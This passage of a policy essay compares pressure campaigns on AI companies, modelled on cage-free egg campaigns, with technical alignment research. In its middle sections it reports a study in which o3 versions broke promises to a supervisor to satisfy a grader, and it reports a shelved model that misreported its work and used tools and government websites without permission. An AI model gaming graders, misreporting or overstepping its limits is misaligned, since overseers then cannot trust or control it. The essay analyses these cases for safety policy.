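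The best-known estimate of cost-effectiveness comes from Saulius Šimčikas of the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In 2019 he estimated that corporate campaigns for hens and for chickens raised for meat affected between 9 and 120 years of chicken life per dollar. The range is wide because nobody knows how long the birds would otherwise have waited. Suppose campaigns costing $20 million win pledges covering 100 million hens, companies carry out half of the change, and the hens would have stayed in cages for another eight years:

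100 million × 0.5 × 8 / $20 million = 20 hen-years per dollar

If a law would have freed the same hens after two years, the result is only 5. Šimčikas made his estimate long before the 2025 deadlines, so he had to guess how many companies would comply. A year of life affected also still includes suffering, though the Welfare Footprint Project, cited in Open Philanthropy's *Ten big wins in 2024 for farmed animals*, estimates that cage-free hens suffer less than half as much as caged ones.

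### Which boycotts win concessions

The egg data show how often companies keep a promise, but not how often campaigners win one, because the groups don't publish a full list of companies that refused. For *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), the sociologist Brayden King studied well over 100 boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Roughly a third won some concession. The rate for all boycotts is probably lower, since most never reach a national newspaper.

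Boycotts that got more media attention were more likely to succeed, and companies whose reputations had recently declined were more likely to give in. Few boycotts noticeably reduce sales, so King argues that the threat to a company's image matters more. This fits QuitGPT, which got a lot of coverage and probably cost OpenAI little revenue. But King's result is about declining reputations, not bad ones. A company that has just lost the public's trust may give in to recover it, while one that never had much trust has less to protect. The lowest-ranked companies in the AI Safety Index may also have little to protect.

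### Does the model fit AI?

AI campaigners who want to copy the egg campaigns argue that AI safety has respected experts and street protesters but few professional groups in between whose paid staff negotiate with companies and embarrass those that refuse. The success of such groups would depend heavily on what they asked for.

| | Cage-free pledge | Publishing a test report | Halting a training run |
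|---|---|---|---|
| Possible targets | Thousands of food companies | A few frontier AI companies | The same few |
| Cost of complying | Small and known in advance | Staff time, and perhaps embarrassment | Possibly billions of dollars in lost sales |
| How outsiders can check | Company reports and purchase records | Read the report and its date | Inspect data centres |
| Do rivals gain? | Slightly, from shoppers who want cheaper eggs | Very little | Yes, they may take the lead |
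| Does partial success help? | Yes, for every hen out of a cage | Yes, for every model it covers | Perhaps not, if a rival builds the same system |

Egg campaigners have thousands of targets, so they can start with an easy one and use its pledge to press its competitors. Most of the big American grocers pledged within a few months in 2016. There are only a few frontier AI companies, so a few refusals could defeat a campaign aimed at them. But the egg campaigners mostly pressed the buyers, not the farms. The closest equivalent in AI would be to ask banks, hospitals and universities, of which there are thousands, to buy only from developers that publish test results.

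Cost is probably the most important difference. Cage-free eggs cost American farmers 19 cents more per dozen to produce in 2025, according to Bollard and Buckland. A restaurant chain that uses 10 million dozen a year would pay about $1.9 million more if farmers passed on exactly that cost. If the chain expects a campaign to cost $3 million in lost business and managers' time, giving in is cheaper. If a six-month halt would cost Northgate AI, the invented company, $5 billion, campaigners would have to threaten it with a loss of more than $5 billion.

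Costs may also explain which food companies broke their pledges. In mid-2025 a Target store in Chicago charged $1.70 more for its cheapest cage-free eggs than for its cheapest caged ones. In Michigan, which bans caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs at the Chicago store's price for caged ones. A supermarket that stops selling caged eggs may therefore lose a profitable premium as well as paying the extra 19 cents. A manufacturer that puts eggs in soup or biscuits doesn't earn that premium.

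One reply to the argument about cost is that a race makes AI companies easier to hurt. If a delay of a few months would cost a company billions, anyone who can cause one can make a powerful threat. Employees can do this, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023, and so can chip suppliers. But a group that relies mainly on petitions and bad publicity doesn't gain this leverage, because these rarely delay anything.

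Egg campaigners also had a clear standard to ask for. "Cage-free" has a definition that a buyer can put in a contract, whereas "adequate safety testing" is so vague that a company can promise it without committing to much. Campaigners for meat chickens had a similar problem, because they wanted healthier breeds before researchers had established which breeds those were. They asked companies to promise to use whatever breeds an independent certifier later approved. An AI company could likewise promise to run whatever tests an outside body later approves and to publish the results.

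A cage-free campaign that persuades only some companies still helps, because each hen that leaves a cage is better off whatever happens to the others. For AI, partial success is more complicated than the table suggests, since its value depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose each of five companies independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 4.9 per cent a year, and persuading four of them to stop would cut it to 1 per cent. But if the danger comes from a particular kind of system, and the fifth company will build it a few months later anyway, persuading the other four achieves little.

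The requests most like a cage-free pledge are therefore specific, inexpensive to meet and visible from outside the company. A campaign could ask a company to publish a test report on the day it releases a model, name its outside testers, or publish its whistleblowing policy. Google's 34-day delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro was easy to prove because anyone could compare the release date with the report date. Giving outside testers a fixed period before each release is a harder request because the company would lose sales, but campaigners could still check whether it complied. Halting a training run meets almost none of these conditions, and a campaign that relies on embarrassment is unlikely to persuade one company to do it. A halt needs the kind of joint, verified agreement that "Pacing the Frontier" called for.

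A supermarket that keeps its egg pledge directly changes how hens live. The cheap requests have a less direct effect. A test report, for example, lowers risk only if a customer, regulator or court acts on it, or if the company fixes a problem it would have been ashamed to publish.

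## How these levers compare with technical alignment

A published test report helps customers and regulators only if the test measures something that matters. Researchers have to design the test, and if a model fails it, they have to find a fix. Outside pressure can make a company use an existing safety method or wait for a new one, but someone still has to invent the new one.

### What each route assumes

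Both routes to safer AI depend on a chain of assumptions, and each fails if any link does.

| | Technical alignment | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Can it start? | Researchers can find a method in time | The company has something to lose by refusing |
| Is it the right thing? | The method will still work in more capable systems | Campaigners know what to ask for |
| Does it happen? | Companies will use the method | Outsiders can check that the company complied |

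Developers may not use a sound alignment method because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others (an externality). Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, doubts that market forces will deal with rare catastrophes and wants regulation that prepares for them. His doubt also applies to customers and investors, since they wouldn't bear most of the harm either.

When a campaign fails, people usually find out. The signatories of "We Will Not Be Divided" knew within hours that OpenAI had kept its Pentagon contract. A failed alignment method can look successful for much longer, because a model may behave well in every test for the wrong reason.

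### An experiment on reward-seeking

In reinforcement learning, a grader, often an automated program, scores a model's work. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they intend, but it may instead learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one act the same way, so developers can't tell them apart with ordinary tests.

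Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs about the grader. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences.

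They could have put these claims in the prompt, but a capable model might have disbelieved them or realised it was being tested. The documents also described only what the grader and the leaders wanted, not how any AI system had behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its programming task only by breaking that promise. The researchers ran this test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from the same reinforcement learning run, neither of which had any safety training. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise.

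| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If a model had favored what OpenAI's leaders wanted, the difference would have been negative, because the leaders always wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. Both versions favored what the grader rewarded, the late one far more strongly.

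Odds make the change clearer. If a model breaks its promise with probability p, the odds are p / (1 − p). For the late version they are

0.87 / 0.13 = 6.7 if it believes the grader rewards completion

0.09 / 0.91 = 0.099 if it believes the grader rewards honesty

The change of belief therefore multiplies the odds by about 68, compared with about 2 for the early version. The late version broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time even before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to cheat.

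Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in choices where neither option is better, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks in code. They compared four versions of o3 on 14 sets of coding tasks. The grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented EU law. When the documents set two of those others against each other, their relative influence changed much less. If the later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, these comparisons should have shifted too.

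To check the method, the team also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one the users and one the leaders. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison, though the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. Redwood Research supplied another copy that had learned to cheat on coding tests by editing them. The grader's influence on coding style was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one.

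### Do the results carry over to later models?

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the leading companies have released several generations of models since. The version that customers used also had safety training, so the 87 per cent is not an estimate of how often o3 broke promises in use. The rising trend comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. An AI system that spends days on a research project could behave differently.

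There are still good reasons to expect the problem in newer models. Working out what the grader wants helps in almost any training task, so more reinforcement learning gives a model more opportunities to learn this strategy. Companies have been doing much more of this training. Højmark and colleagues also cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, where METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing.

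The measurement may not work on future models. A more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide its real preferences. The researchers also had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. If a future model showed no sign of reward-seeking, they couldn't easily tell whether it was well aligned, had detected the test, or needed a different set of documents. Evidence of reward-seeking would therefore be easier to trust than a lack of it. The general finding that reinforcement learning can make models more responsive to the grader is also more likely to hold than any of the percentages.

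The study doesn't offer a fix. Developers usually correct bad behaviour by training against it, but a reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets the same score as a well-aligned one, so training has nothing to penalise.

### Experiments and case histories

Technical research gives much better evidence about causes than studying these levers does. Højmark and colleagues could hold nearly everything constant except the model's beliefs, and repeat each test hundreds of times. Nobody can do this with a company. When OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract, for example, nobody could test whether it would have done the same if it had faced only the boycott.

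Case histories are stronger in another respect, because they record what companies did when money was at stake. A broken promise about an editing tool harms nobody, and it takes several further assumptions to get from there to an AI system that escapes human control. Character.AI did bar minors from open-ended chats, and teenagers lost access to a product that had allegedly harmed others, although what caused the decision is uncertain.

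Past results can mislead in both fields. The methods Google's employees used to win a pledge against AI weapons in 2018 might well have failed in 2026, and a safeguard that works on this year's model may fail on the next. Researchers can rerun their tests on each new model, but campaigners may have to wait years for a comparable dispute.

Researchers can repeat an experiment only if they have access to the models. Anyone with enough computing power can download gpt-oss-120b and check that part of the study, but outsiders can examine the intermediate versions of o3 only if OpenAI agrees. Pressure on companies to admit outside evaluators could therefore improve the technical evidence. Non-technical levers also depend on technical work, because insurers, large customers and courts need reliable tests to tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

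### The alignment tax

A company may decline to use a sound method because of the alignment tax, the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building a safer system. Suppose researchers invent a training method that makes a model much more honest. For Northgate AI, the invented company, using it would mean:

- $10 million of extra computing
- $25 million of sales lost during a two-month delay
- $5 million of sales lost because the safer model refuses some tasks that a competitor's model will do

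The tax is $40 million. Northgate expects that skipping the method would cost it $20 million in lost customers and legal claims, so it skips the method.

Researchers then find a way to apply the method without any delay, which cuts the tax to $15 million. Northgate now saves $5 million by using it. Neither the research nor this amount of outside pressure alone would have led Northgate to use the method. Greater pressure could have done so without the research, but only if it cost Northgate more than $40 million.

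An agreement that binds every company can also lower the tax, which is the economic reason for pacing AI development jointly. If Northgate's competitors had to use the same method and accept the same delay, many of its customers would have nowhere else to go, and Northgate would keep much of the $30 million in sales it would otherwise lose.

Some safety work also benefits companies commercially. Training on human judgements made chatbots more pleasant and useful as well as less likely to give harmful answers, so companies adopted it without much outside pressure. Campaigns are most useful for methods that reduce risk but make the product slower, more expensive or less capable.

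### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI incurred an alignment tax in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In a Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) described the model as better than the company's earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had regressed in two areas: it was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

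These faults were especially worrying in this family of models. Earlier that month, OpenAI had announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. A model with such abilities can do much more damage than an ordinary chatbot if it exceeds its instructions.

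The fault and the improvement may have been closely related. Jain said the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story in Japan Today. A persistent agent looks for ways around obstacles, and an obstacle may be a permission it doesn't have. If OpenAI makes the model stop and ask more often, it will finish fewer tasks alone, and customers are partly paying for that ability to work alone.

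The shelving depended on both a technical test and an internal rule. The tests showed that the model had become less honest, and OpenAI shelved it because it fell short of the company's release standard, which Jain called a "bar". Northgate's four biologists had a test but no such rule. Written company policies often combine a test with a rule. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, for example, a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the right safeguards are ready.

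How well an internal rule works depends on the managers who apply it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company can't release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, but OpenAI's leaders can reject the safeguards that its internal safety group recommends. If GPT-6.1 Astra went through a similar process, its release depended partly on whether the leaders were willing to lose sales by delaying it.

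Outside pressure may have made OpenAI more willing to act on the test results. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, it had published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which tied the pace of development to new safeguards. A week before the shelving, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. It announced the shelving a day before AI executives were due at the White House. The test results alone could have been enough, but by then OpenAI also had more to lose from another incident.

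The tax was also fairly small. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other models the week before the announcement (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so it had new products to sell. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company that had fallen behind its competitors and had nothing else ready would find the same decision much harder.

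Withholding a model from customers also doesn't remove the risk of using it inside the company. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Jain said OpenAI wanted its internal development to be safe too. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for each stage, including alignment tests and close monitoring of models it uses internally.

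Jackson (2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*) credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make that decision. The case supports both points. OpenAI acted on the tests it had, but if its leaders had released the model, customers might have learned of its faults only by using it.

### Which link to strengthen

A toy example shows how the value of each kind of work depends on the other. Suppose a sound alignment method will exist in time with probability 0.3, and the companies that need it will adopt it with probability 0.5. These numbers are invented. The chance that the method both exists and gets used is

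0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

Ten more percentage points on the first probability give

0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, a gain of 0.05

Ten more points on the second give

0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, a gain of 0.03

Ten points of research progress help more here than ten points of adoption, because finding a method is less likely than getting it adopted. But the research might also cost more. If it costs more than about 1.7 times as much (0.05 / 0.03), a donor would do better to fund adoption.

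The example assumes that pressure affects only adoption. Pressure can also delay a dangerous system and give researchers more time. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of adoption to 0.6 and also wins a delay that raises the chance of finding a method from 0.3 to 0.36. The result is

0.36 × 0.6 = 0.216

The gain is now 0.066, more than the research alone achieved. Research can also lower the alignment tax, which makes developers more likely to adopt alignment methods, but some alignment research makes models more useful and so may speed up the race.

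The example also treats the companies as a single company. Suppose four companies all have to adopt the method, because any one of them could cause a catastrophe. If each adopts it independently with probability 0.5, the chance that all four do is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. The overall chance drops to about 0.02. But the companies' decisions are linked, because they watch one another and face the same laws, so the true figure could be much higher.

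For many present harms, the first probability is already close to 1. Character.AI didn't need a scientific breakthrough to stop open-ended chats with children, and Google didn't need one to publish a safety report. Here more alignment research adds almost nothing, and the outcome depends on whether the company acts.

### Can incentives buy an unsolved method?

The case for putting technical work first on the hardest risks is that incentives can't produce a solution nobody knows how to make. A court can threaten a company with a $10 billion judgment, but that won't show its engineers how to distinguish a well-aligned model from one that has only learned to score well with its grader. The company can stop, accept the risk, or adopt something that looks like a solution.

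Pressure could even make the last choice more likely. An insurer that offers a discount for good alignment scores gives the company a reason to raise them, and a reward-seeking model may score very well. The insurer would then lower the premium for a model that might behave badly when nobody is checking it, which would be safetywashing even if everyone involved were sincere.

A company can hold a model back without knowing how to fix it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it had failed its tests, before anyone had shown how to make such a model reliably honest. Investors, staff and customers can also press a company to hire more alignment researchers, give them more computing power and let outsiders study unreleased models, although this can't guarantee that the research succeeds.

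Holding a model back only delays the problem, as someone who puts technical work first can point out. Competitors continue, and eventually someone must either solve the problem or keep every dangerous system out of use indefinitely. The delay is still worthwhile if researchers use it well, though its value also depends on how close they are to a solution. A joint delay of two years could be decisive if they need two more years, but if they need thirty, campaigners would have to sustain a far longer halt than any company or government has agreed to.

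### Is the model the right place to intervene?

Other critics think AI governance already pays too much attention to models. In *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Deirdre Mulligan, Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang argue that harm comes from how a model interacts with people, organisations and other technology. They say existing practice usually starts with a dangerous capability and looks for ways to control the model. They want policymakers to start with the harm instead and work backwards to all the places where someone could prevent it.

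Relying on technical alignment alone has been compared to the response to Hurricane Katrina. New Orleans got a $14.5 billion flood control system after its levees failed. The system reduces the risk of flooding, but it doesn't repair the weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure that also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths.

Their main AI example is sexual images that people make or share without the subject's consent. A model developer can train its image generator to refuse such requests, but a user can switch to a generator without that safeguard. Others can act too:

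- Companies that assemble training data can remove abusive images before any developer uses them.
- Payment firms can refuse to serve sites that sell the images.
- Search engines can remove reported images from their results.
- Websites can take images down when a victim reports them, as US law has required since the Take It Down Act of 2025.

Several of these actions need no alignment research. Some rely on knowledge that AI companies lack, since groups that work with victims can better judge which images are abusive. The critics therefore want regulators to rely less on developers, who are not independent, and to bring in outsiders with relevant expertise. Each company or agency that uses an AI system would assess the risks of its own use.

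People who favour work on models reply that a fix made during training or before release can protect against many later uses at once. A developer that removes a model's ability to help with a dangerous virus doesn't have to find everyone who might ask for that help. Working backwards from harm is also difficult when the harm has never happened. In the Hugging Face incident, the models did damage during a test, before any customer could assess how to use them.

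Mulligan and her co-authors could answer that better containment and faster reporting would have helped in that incident, regardless of the models' goals. They accept that model tests and safeguards are necessary but object to relying on them alone. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to balance safeguards in the model with measures outside it, and the right balance depends on the risk. There are many useful places to act outside the model against abusive images, but fewer for a system that could evade its developer's control, and most of those are inside the company.

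Aligning models and pressuring their developers both get harder as more companies learn to build advanced AI. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling which systems get built, and how they spread, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. They recommend that society also adapt, by reducing the damage a given AI capability can do once many people have it. For example, a hospital that patches its software quickly is safer from AI-assisted attacks, even if the company that made the model ignored campaigns and alignment methods.
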